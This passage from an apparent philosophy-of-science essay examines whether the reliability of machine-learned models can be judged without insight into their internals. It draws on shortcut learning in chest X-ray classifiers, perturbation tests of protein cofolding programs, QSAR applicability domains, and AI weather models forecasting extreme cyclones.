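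To test whether a pneumonia network would use this information, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When 5 per cent of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

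A certifier could have asked for the Indiana test without knowing how networks work, since doctors have long known that hospitals differ. But that test only showed that something was wrong. The explanation came from the table of disease rates, which is information about the model's training.

At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues learned how the network did it only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

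Training a second network to guess where an image came from is therefore a useful test for someone who suspects that the ward might matter but doesn't know what trace it leaves in the image. The test might well have exposed the unrecorded compression setting imagined earlier, provided that the setting differed between wards and the hospital had recorded the ward. But it shows only that the information is in the image. She would still need something like the experiment with artificial disease rates to find out whether networks use it.

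The Indiana result is less certain than the others because the set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The score of 0.815 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks that Zech and colleagues trained on one hospital's data did about as well on the Indiana set as on data from that hospital.

### Letters in the corner of the image

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, the same flaw as in Wu and Zhang's photographs of criminals and non-criminals. They built a training set the same way, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific articles and websites,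 and the NIH X-rays as negatives. By their measure, a network trained on it lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spain. They also trained a network on the Spanish images, which they had expected to be safer because they came from a single region. That network also lost much of its performance when they tested it on the first set.

Researchers used heat maps to find out what a network relied on to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, the arrows in published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then checked the maps by altering images. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For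 comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

This is a real example of using an explanation tool without trusting it. The heat map suggested what to perturb, and the perturbation test supplied the evidence. Radiologists' knowledge was also needed to establish that doctors don't look for COVID-19 in the diaphragm or at the image edges. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is hard to decide which features are spurious without knowledge of the subject, so many detection tools show an expert what the model focuses on and let the expert decide.

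DeGrave and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on tests at other hospitals. Networks could detect a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. A doctor who asked for validation at a new hospital would then be wrongly reassured.

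Subject knowledge may be more useful earlier, when people collect the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in a widely used collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither was a shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Yet when DeGrave and colleagues paired Spanish positive images from one of those three with another hospital's negatives, their second network learned other kinds of shortcuts. Testing with single-property networks can therefore rule out only the properties that somebody has built a network for. According to *A Pipeline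 for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts occur across diseases and network designs, and more data does not necessarily help.

### The asthma rule

Durán's example of conflicting indicators, a pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk, seems at first to support the view that judging a model's reliability requires insight into how it works. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a weight.

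A less accurate system, which learned rules people could read, produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. The rule was therefore dangerous as a guide to who could safely go home.

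The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix this, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided not to use the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got more intensive treatment and so looked safe. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

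Their caution seems to have been justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It predicts risk by adding up separate contributions:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g is a fixed function that converts the probability of death into a score, β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score. The last sum covers ten pairs of features the model treats jointly. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. Anyone can look at its curves, which showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that the neural network of the 1990s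 had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning system had produced no rules about them.

Doctors in the 1990s knew a great deal about chest pain, but this target knowledge did not lead them to suspect the model. They could tell that the curve was misleading only once they saw it.

However, the researchers looked inside another model that they had trained on the same patients, not inside the neural network, so they gained insight into the data. They could also have tested the network from outside. The patients' records had 46 features, and a computer could take each record, change "asthma" to "no asthma", see whether the predicted risk rose, and repeat this for every feature and for all 1,035 pairs. A doctor could then check for results that made no medical sense, without having to suspect asthma or chest pain in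 advance. Some altered records would describe patients who could hardly exist, and the network's predictions for them might mean little, but the test would probably have revealed the asthma pattern. This method works because the records were already divided into named features, which an X-ray is not.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) turned this kind of comparison into a procedure. Clinicians ranked groups of patients, each defined by a simple rule, by how likely they thought the patients were to die. The study then compared this ranking with how many had died. The largest disagreements revealed problems in the data, including one in the blood oxygen measurements. Because the clinicians answered a fixed set of questions, nobody had to know in advance which question would reveal a problem.

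Knowing how the data arose would have been better still. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes the problem to the mismatch noted earlier, between risk under the usual treatment, which the model predicted, and risk at home. Anyone who saw this mismatch could have predicted that every condition doctors treat urgently, including chest pain, would look safe. The same article criticises Caruana and colleagues for changing the weights that looked wrong instead of pointing out that the model was being used for the wrong purpose.

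That criticism seems right, because doctors will correct only the errors that look strange. If hospitals also treated very old patients more intensively, the model would understate their risk at home, but its curve for age would still rise, so no doctor would see anything odd in it.

### Altering the place where a drug binds

Chemistry supplied the tests in a recent study of programs that predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein, which drug designers need to know. One of these programs, AlphaFold 3, does very well on standard benchmarks. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives its success rate on one of them as 80.5 per cent, counting a prediction as a success if it puts the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

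Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such programs respond to the chemistry. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the protein hold it in a pocket. Masters and colleagues made three versions of the protein, each replacing the eleven amino acids (its building blocks) that touch the ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one very different from it in size and polarity.

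All four programs kept the ATP in the same position after glycine replaced everything that had held it there. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, two programs still placed the ATP entirely inside, and some predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The third alteration did not dislodge the ATP either. The programs had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on MEK1, a protein that was not in any program's training data. Three of the four programs placed MEK1's molecule in almost the same position after each alteration. The fourth had misplaced it even in the unaltered protein. Masters and colleagues then altered 285 proteins and tested only AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its confident predictions, 78 per cent matched the known position for the original proteins, and between 42 and 52 per cent still did after the alterations.

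A perturbation test can be no more reliable than the tester's idea of the right answer. Masters and colleagues checked theirs by simulating the physics of each altered system to see how often ATP would stay in place. It stayed in the normal pocket 61 per cent of the time, in the glycine pocket 42 per cent, and never in the phenylalanine pocket or the one with dissimilar amino acids. A prediction that leaves ATP in place is therefore clearly wrong for the last two, but not for the glycine version.

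Masters and colleagues' simulations also cast doubt on one of their own judgements. In another test, they added methyl groups one by one to glucose, expecting each to make it fit its protein less well. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation the glucose was still bound 81 per cent of the time after one methyl group and 6 per cent after two, so the programs that left it in place after the first may have been right. A chemist can be wrong about the effect of a perturbation she chose herself, although here the correction came from more chemistry and physics.

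Masters and colleagues explained the failures by the programs' design. Most of these programs search databases for related proteins and known structures and use what they find as input. A protein with a few altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the search probably returns the same results and the network receives almost the same input as before. This explanation draws on knowledge of the training, in the broad sense that includes design choices, and needs no insight into the trained weights. They did not test the explanation, for example by running the programs without the search.

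Another group's benchmark, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, showed that the accuracy of such programs depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data, whichever measure of success it used. Designing that study required knowledge of the training data as well as chemistry. A program that fails a chemist's test can still be useful. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tests on already known molecules suggested that structures from AlphaFold 2, an earlier program, were less accurate for placing molecules than experimental structures. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new molecules that bind, they found about the same number with each, of about the same quality.

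### Changes that people cannot see

Subject experts could have proposed most of the tests so far, or at least recognised their point. The objector has better evidence in a kind of change that no expert on lungs or moles would think to test. An accurate classifier can change its answer when an image is altered so slightly that people notice no difference. Masters and colleagues report that researchers also searched for changes to proteins that biologists would consider minor, and found some that made AlphaFold 2 predict a very different structure. They add that nearly all deep networks have this weakness unless their developers specifically constrain them.

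A radiologist knows the right answer to such a test, since two images that look identical to her should get the same diagnosis. But she would never think to run it, because she can't see any difference between the images. She is also unlikely to find a failure by accident, because small random changes, such as scanner noise, are usually harmless, and people find the harmful ones by searching for them. The training records would not help her, because the weakness does not come from a mislabelled image or a hospital with unusual data. People discovered it by studying how networks in general respond to their inputs.

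Defenders of computational reliabilism can answer that the discovery is now public, so a certifier can add the test to her list without knowing why networks have this weakness. They can also answer that patients do not arrive with carefully altered images, so the 3/n bound still holds for the patients she sampled. The second answer works for an ordinary hospital but not where someone would profit from a wrong output, because the altered images would then come from a population nobody sampled. With the first answer, defenders concede a good deal, because one test on the certifier's list now comes from people who studied networks, and her knowledge of lungs gives her no reason to think it will be the last.

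### Counting the cases

| Case | What suggested the test | How people knew the outputs were wrong | Insight into the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina and skin models (D'Amour and colleagues) | Which cameras and patients clinics would have | Labelled images | None |
| Pneumonia X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | Differences between hospitals and their rates of disease | Labelled images | None (heat maps explained a second network) |
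| COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Where the images came from, then heat maps | Labelled images and radiology | Partial, from heat maps |
| Deaths from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | A readable model of the same patients | Medical knowledge | None into the neural network |
| Binding sites (Masters and colleagues) | Chemistry | Physical simulation | None |
| Changes people cannot see | Study of networks in general | Anyone can tell | General, not about one network |

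Nobody in these cases traced how a particular network got from input to output, so the cases count against the claim that a judge must know the mechanism. They give the second reply only limited support. The binding-site tests came from chemistry alone, but every medical case drew on knowledge of the training data, even if only knowledge of which camera was missing. Together, the cases best fit the training version of the objection.

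The count is biased, however, because it includes only faults that somebody found. If some faults can be found only by examining the weights, and few people do that, few such faults will be on record. The research teams also mixed different kinds of knowledge, so we can't tell what the doctors or the engineers would have found on their own.

One experiment comes close to separating them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a study in which practitioners used explanation tools to look for a model's reliance on spurious signals. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group what signals might be there and left the other group uninformed. None of the tools helped the uninformed group detect the problem. Heat maps did draw attention to the left-right markers in the COVID-19 case, but DeGrave and colleagues were closer to the informed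 group, since they already knew that their images came from different sources and they cite Zech and colleagues' finding about text on X-rays.

That study varied whether people had been given a hypothesis, but the present dispute is about where hypotheses come from, so an experiment to settle it would vary what people know about the model. Researchers could train a large number of X-ray classifiers, give half of them a known fault, and hand them all to rival teams without saying which are faulty. One team of radiologists would get only the classifiers' outputs. Another would also get the training data and records, and a third would get all of that plus the weights and the tools for studying them. Each team would have the same amount of time, and the researchers would count both the faults it found and the sound models it wrongly flagged. Researchers have already run similar team audits on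 language models.

If one team could find half of the faults and another four fifths, each would need to examine roughly 40 faulty models to have a good chance of telling that difference from luck. Some faults should be visible in the records, as the rates of disease at the two hospitals were, and others, like the compression setting, should appear in no record. If the radiologists matched the other teams on both kinds, the second reply would be right about which tests matter. If only the team with the weights found the unrecorded faults, the objector would have a class of ordinary faults that people can find only by looking inside the model, which the published cases lack.

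The main weakness of this design is that the researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. They could reduce this weakness by including faults that arose by accident, such as the reversed images at Mount Sinai, which the people who worked with the data had overlooked.

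## Where a model stops being reliable

A certifier who finds no serious fault in a model must still say which cases her verdict covers. This range is the model's domain of applicability, and critics of computational reliabilism think nobody can determine its limits without knowing how the model gets from input to output. Part of this problem predates machine learning, because any reliabilist who calls a process reliable has to say which cases count.

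### The generality problem

Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, gives the example of Jones, who comes to believe from reading his local newspaper that he has won the lottery. A single episode like this has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process does, and this episode belongs to many types. "Reading the local newspaper" is probably reliable, but "reading" may not be, because it covers everything anyone has ever written. If the type is so narrow that this episode is its only member, the type is perfectly reliable if Jones did win and perfectly unreliable if he didn't.

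Very narrow types have what the philosopher Richard Feldman called the single case problem, because their reliability depends only on whether one belief was true. Very broad types have what he called the no distinction problem, because they lump together beliefs of obviously different quality. In 1998 Feldman and Earl Conee reviewed the proposed rules for picking the right type, rejected all of them, and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Alston, for example, had suggested that each process belongs to something like a natural kind, as each of us belongs to the kind "human being". Conee and Feldman answered that recognising a face is an organic process, a visual process and a facial-recognition process, and that all of these look like natural kinds.

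Olsson replies that reliabilism is a theory of what justification is, and that its defenders don't usually offer it as a way to decide who is justified. He also suspects that people mostly agree on how to classify processes, though he thinks only experiments can settle whether they do.

This reply protects the theory, but a certifier still needs a way to choose the level at which to judge reliability. The scanner model, for example, diagnoses from the type of scanner alone. On the original test, believing the model is right 90 per cent of the time, but believing it about healthy patients with portable X-rays is never right. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, sees the same difficulty in comparing a model with a doctor. The result may differ for the whole population, the local community and patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to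 prefer one of these levels.

### Buijsman's smaller range

Even if we agree that a doctor's process is "believing what this classifier outputs", Buijsman points out that we still have to choose the instances over which to measure its success. Reliabilists rarely discuss this choice and usually count every possible instance. Almost no machine-learned model could pass that test. Many possible images are static, and few classifiers can label an image as nonsense. Classifiers also fail on realistic images. When Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles, a program that had recognised a motor scooter with complete confidence classified it as a parachute, and it misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses. Programs that predicted demand for goods worked well until the pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks.

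Buijsman thinks some people can probably get justified beliefs from such models, since the models often do better than people within a limited field. He therefore measures reliability over a smaller set of cases.

A reliabilist might prefer to measure reliability across all instances of a narrower type of process, such as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles". Buijsman argues that most accounts of process types rule this out, because they define types by what happens in the believer's mind, and a user who sees only the output goes through the same mental process every time. James Beebe's account does allow it, since he divides a process by any factor that changes its success rate. But his account sets no limit on how narrow a type can be. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, so on Beebe's account "adding when both numbers are 2" is a reliable process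 of its own.

Buijsman also considers Peter Graham's view that a process should be reliable in normal circumstances. If normal circumstances are those of the training data, they may leave out ordinary cases. Programs that guessed people's gender from photographs were right for 99 per cent of white men but only 65.3 per cent of the group they did worst on. If normal circumstances are the ones the designers intended, we could not trust GPT-3, an early large language model, on the many tasks it unexpectedly did well.

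Buijsman proposes restricting the range of cases used to judge reliability by both content and input. If a model reports a hammer in a picture, we should count the cases where it reports a hammer and the cases where there is one. Image classifiers are good at recognizing teapots and bad at recognizing printers, so their average accuracy would mislead us about both. We should also count only inputs that differ from the actual one by small, plausible changes. For a photograph of a white man, these are mainly other photographs of white men. The range must still be reasonably large, and the model's success in it must not be accidental, though Buijsman leaves explaining "accidental" to later work.

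Much now depends on which changes count as small and plausible. Buijsman discusses young birds that recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak. He would test them with beaks of a slightly different shape but not with a spot of another colour, because their recognition process relies on red. This reason supports the critics, since we must know what the process uses. But he also argues that a green spot on a parent is implausible, and we need to know only about birds to judge that.

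The two reasons conflict for the scanner model. If we hold fixed whatever the process uses, we hold the type of scanner fixed and never discover that the model fails when the scanner changes. If we allow every plausible change, we include different scanners, because hospitals use different ones. Plausibility is therefore the better guide, and judging it requires knowledge of hospitals.

### The extrapolator's circle

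A certifier has usually tested a model in only part of its defined range, so defining the range doesn't tell her whether the model is reliable throughout it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. A toxicologist gives a chemical to rats to learn what it does to people. The result carries over only if rats and people are alike in the relevant ways. But if she must study the chemical's effects on people to find that out, she no longer needs the rats.

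Steel's solution is to learn the steps by which the chemical harms animals, then compare species only at the steps where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on grain and nuts, causes liver cancer in rats at doses that mice tolerate. In rats, mice and people, the liver turns aflatoxin into a substance that damages DNA, but mice are much better at neutralising that substance. Researchers could therefore examine this step in human liver tissue, without exposing anyone to the poison, and see that people resemble rats more than mice.

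For a trained network, the matching solution would be to know the steps from input to output and check those a new hospital might disturb, which critics say a judge needs. But a hospital can also avoid the circularity by testing the model on a random sample of its own patients, which is enough to bound the error rate there. At the hospital with only portable scanners, the scanner model would probably be wrong about 18 of the first 20 patients. Subtler faults take longer to find. The hospital would need about a hundred patients with confirmed diagnoses to distinguish a model that is right 82 per cent of the time from one that is right 90 per cent.

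Watson for Oncology shows how such checks work and how people might have predicted their results. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained it. In Bangalore, its advice matched that of local specialists in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that doctors at a Danish hospital had agreed with it only about a third of the time and had stopped using it. STAT also reported that South Korea's national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer there. Anyone who knew those insurance rules and that Watson's advice came from New York could have predicted this mismatch without seeing the software.

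Local testing is not always possible, sometimes because people are using the model to avoid making the measurement, and sometimes because the event they care about has not happened yet.

### Chemicals that nobody has tested

Regulators face this problem with programs that predict from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic. Chemists call them (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*. Under these principles, a model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of its fit, robustness and predictive power, and "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

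The OECD requires a defined domain for these models because they simplify, and so work only for some structures, physical properties and ways of causing harm. It makes the mechanistic interpretation optional because scientists can't always find one, and some models have several. It adds in its notes that the aim is "not to reject models that have no apparent mechanistic basis". So regulators from many countries have agreed that people can define where a model applies without that interpretation.

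This counts less against the critics than it seems to. The OECD uses "mechanistic interpretation" to mean a plausible link between a model's inputs, such as a molecule's solubility, and the harm the model predicts. Finding that link mostly takes knowledge of chemistry and the body, which a chemist could have without knowing how a trained network combines the inputs. The domain also depends on how chemicals cause harm. If a model's training chemicals all damage DNA directly, we have little reason to trust its prediction for a chemical that becomes harmful only after the liver alters it. The OECD requires an unambiguous algorithm so that others can reproduce the predictions, and a network's published weights would allow that even if nobody understood them.

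### Computing a domain from distance

Many methods of defining a model's domain measure how far a new chemical is from the training chemicals. Suppose a developer trained a model on chemicals A to E, describing each by its molecular weight and log P, a measure of how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water. She wants to know whether the model applies to two new chemicals, X and Y.

| Chemical | Molecular weight | log P |
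|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1.0 |
| B | 150 | 1.5 |
| C | 180 | 2.0 |
| D | 210 | 2.5 |
| E | 240 | 3.0 |
| X (new) | 195 | 2.0 |
| Y (new) | 240 | 5.0 |

She can't simply add the differences, because weight varies by tens and log P by fractions. A measure that Buijsman cites divides each difference by a typical deviation for that feature. The median weight in the training set is 180, and the chemicals differ from it by 60, 30, 0, 30 and 60, so the median deviation is 30. For log P it is 0.5. This gives

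distance = (difference in weight) / 30 + (difference in log P) / 0.5

Each training chemical is 2 away from its nearest neighbour (30/30 + 0.5/0.5), so the developer might accept any new chemical within 2 of a training chemical. X is 0.5 from C (15/30 + 0), so it is inside the domain. Y is 4 from E (0 + 2/0.5), so it is outside.

These results depend on the features she chose. If she leaves out log P, Y has the same weight as E, so its distance is 0 and it moves inside. Now suppose X contains an aromatic nitro group, a cluster of atoms that often makes a molecule damage DNA, and no training chemical does. The formula above ignores the group. She can't add it in the same way, because it never varies in the training set, so its median deviation is zero and she would be dividing by zero. She has to decide how much the group matters. If she counts it as 3, X is 3.5 from C and falls outside.

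A chemist can make that decision, though the formula cannot, because she knows which groups matter for which kinds of harm. Lhasa Limited, which makes toxicity software, describes a program that flags a molecule as outside the domain if it has atoms that no fragment in the training set covers. The program highlights those atoms, and an expert can then judge the unfamiliar fragment "using knowledge not contained in the model".

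A chemist's list of features may differ from what the model uses. Developers can avoid choosing features by comparing the network's internal activations for two inputs, and they don't need to understand what the activations mean. But this comparison misses any difference the network ignores. If a network had learned nothing about nitro groups, its activations for a molecule containing one might closely resemble those for training molecules without one.

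The scanner model shows a deeper limit of distance rules. Every image from the hospital with only portable scanners resembles images in the training set, which contained plenty of portable X-rays of both diseased and healthy lungs. A distance rule would accept them all, and the model would diagnose one patient in ten correctly. The share of portable X-rays that show disease at this hospital differs from that in the training set, and a certifier can't detect the difference by measuring one image at a time.

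### From valid models to reliable predictions

Regulators learned from using the 2004 principles that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four requirements for each prediction: the input must be correct, the substance must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulator's purpose. Assessors rate their uncertainty about each element as low, medium or high.

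The OECD defines a model's domain as the range of structures and responses in which it predicts "with a given reliability", but does not prescribe how to set its limits. Developers can generally improve a model's measured performance by narrowing its domain, so a model may score well only because they left out the hard cases. According to the framework, similarity indices alone may also not be enough, because a structural fragment can be crucial to one property and irrelevant to another.

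Assessors should therefore look at how well the model did on similar substances, preferably ones outside its training set. Good results on these can make a prediction more credible even for a substance formally outside the domain. Assessors should also compare the prediction with what chemists know about the substance. If a model predicts that a substance will not cause skin allergies, but chemists know that it binds to proteins, which is one way such allergies start, somebody has to explain the discrepancy. In the UK, the Committee on Mutagenicity's *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* says that assessors generally combine predictions of genotoxicity (damage to genetic material) with experimental data.

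In this system, assessors use extensive knowledge of the target and detailed records of the training data. They can often judge the model's reliability without knowing how it computes, but they treat the limits of that reliability as provisional and check individual predictions near them.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models are a harder test because the rarest storms matter most. Traditional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere. Machine-learning models learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and repeat this step to forecast several days ahead. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

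Researchers trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested them on all 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

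The versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the difference between them. But the depleted version, trained without strong storms, could not forecast how intense the Category 5 cyclones became. When Hurricane Lee formed in 2023, its winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the full and control versions had its pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the level required for a Category 5 storm. The depleted version predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and its forecasts never went below 980. Its output gave no sign of a problem. When forecasts began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the depleted version weakened the storm towards the strengths in that data.

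A domain based on pressure alone would have included these storms, because the depleted data still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals from storms outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues think those examples did not help because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive the others, so pressure and wind are related differently in each. A meteorologist could give this explanation without knowing how the network works internally.

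Meteorology was less useful for predicting where the model would succeed, and Sun and colleagues had to find out by training and testing it. They also trained versions without strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the region left out, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms their forecasts were about as good as the full version's. Sun and colleagues call this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal the region, so a network could have learned that strong storms occur in only one ocean.

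Withholding strong storms from a model's training data is a useful way around the extrapolator's circle. Nobody can test a model on a storm that has never happened, but researchers can train it without some past storms and then test it on those. They need the training data and the means to retrain the model, but they don't need to understand how the network computes. However, the result applies to the retrained models, not to the finished model that a forecaster uses, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their random seed can behave differently on unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to similar weather models, but they tested only FourCastNet.

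### Disturbances with known outcomes

Physics can also supply tests outside the training data. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, started another model, Pangu-Weather, from a steady, average atmosphere that was smoother than any day in its training data. They added local disturbances whose outcomes were already known from theory and observation. Disturbances take time to spread in the real atmosphere, but nothing in the training imposed this limit, so they expected the effects to appear worldwide at once.

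The effects spread gradually instead. In one test, researchers lowered the pressure at one height over the North Pacific without adding the winds that normally accompany a low. Air began flowing towards the low, and over six hours the wind turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere, until it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. In another test, they placed lows of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals failed to develop, and stronger ones became hurricanes. A disturbance that had grown rapidly died away when they removed the moisture from the air.

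Hakim and Masanam chose these tests and judged the results using only knowledge of the atmosphere, which supports the second reply. They claim only that the outcomes are right "qualitatively, if not quantitatively", and they did not run the same tests on a physics-based program. The results also do not show where the model stops being reliable. A model that turns a weak low into a realistic hurricane may still fail on storms stronger than those in its training data, as the depleted FourCastNet did.

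A model's failure on a physical test doesn't show where it stops being reliable either. In a strong cyclone, the wind and the pressure differences around the centre balance each other. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from both the full and the depleted versions broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, although the full version forecast the storms' strength fairly well.

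Results for newer models are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 cyclones. These models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, so people can judge how uncertain the forecasts are. FGN assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the European weather centre's physics-based system did for about 90 per cent of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that could be scored. But FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based system estimated more accurately.

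FGN therefore predicts a cyclone's path more reliably than its wind strength, which supports Buijsman's view that we should measure reliability separately for different kinds of content. The training data may explain part of the weakness, since Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5, the weather record on which all three models trained, underestimates cyclone winds. GenCast and FGN kept some of this bias after further training on newer data, but the study's design could not isolate the effect of that training.

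### A record earned by an earlier version

A certifier may correctly identify where a model is reliable, but that boundary may no longer hold after developers change the model. They often have to change it because hospitals replace software, populations change and diseases become more or less common. Hatherley points out that even a small change, such as presenting the same training data in a different order, can produce a substantially different model.

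He distinguishes change over time from variation between places. The same symptoms may get a different diagnosis after an update. If two hospitals update their copies on their own patients, the copies may give different diagnoses for the same symptoms on the same day. A product's record then combines the records of several models. This makes the generality problem practical, because "believing this product" and "believing this version at this hospital" can have different success rates.

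Retesting after an update is necessary, but an overall score can hide important changes. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the new one is right about 920. Researchers measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If this is 95 per cent, the new version gets 45 of those 900 patients wrong but corrects 65 of the old version's 100 mistakes. A doctor who has learned when to trust the old version may now accept the 45 new errors. Hatherley cites evidence that teams of people and models can perform much worse for a while after an update.

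"Update opacity" is Hatherley's term for experts' inability to say why a new version of a model answers differently from the old one. He argues that ordinary explanation tools don't help, because they describe only the current version, and that developers often neglect to revise their documentation. He is right that validation cannot remove this opacity, but a certifier can still find the 45 patients by running both versions on the same cases and giving the disagreements to a radiologist.

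After an update, a model's user can't assume that the old boundary still holds. A domain defined by distance from the training data can shift when an update changes that data, and an error bound from 3,000 clean cases applies only to the version tested. Under the 2023 framework, assessors whose version of a chemical model differs from the documented one should investigate any differences in its outputs. A hospital following the same practice with a model that updates every few days would have to do this continually.

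### Drawing the boundary in advance

The cases so far show that people can find some of the limits of a model's reliability without knowing how it works. They don't show that people can predict all of those limits, because in most cases somebody tested the model first and explained the failure afterwards. To settle this, researchers would have to ask people to predict where a model will fail before anyone tests it.

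Chemistry would be a good place to start, since laboratories can test some kinds of toxicity quickly. Researchers could take 1,000 untested chemicals and ask several teams to mark a group for which at least 90 per cent of a model's predictions will be right. As in the proposed trial with X-ray classifiers, one team would have only subject knowledge, another would also have the training data, and a third would have the weights as well. A simple distance rule, applied without experts, would be the baseline. The laboratory would then test all the chemicals.

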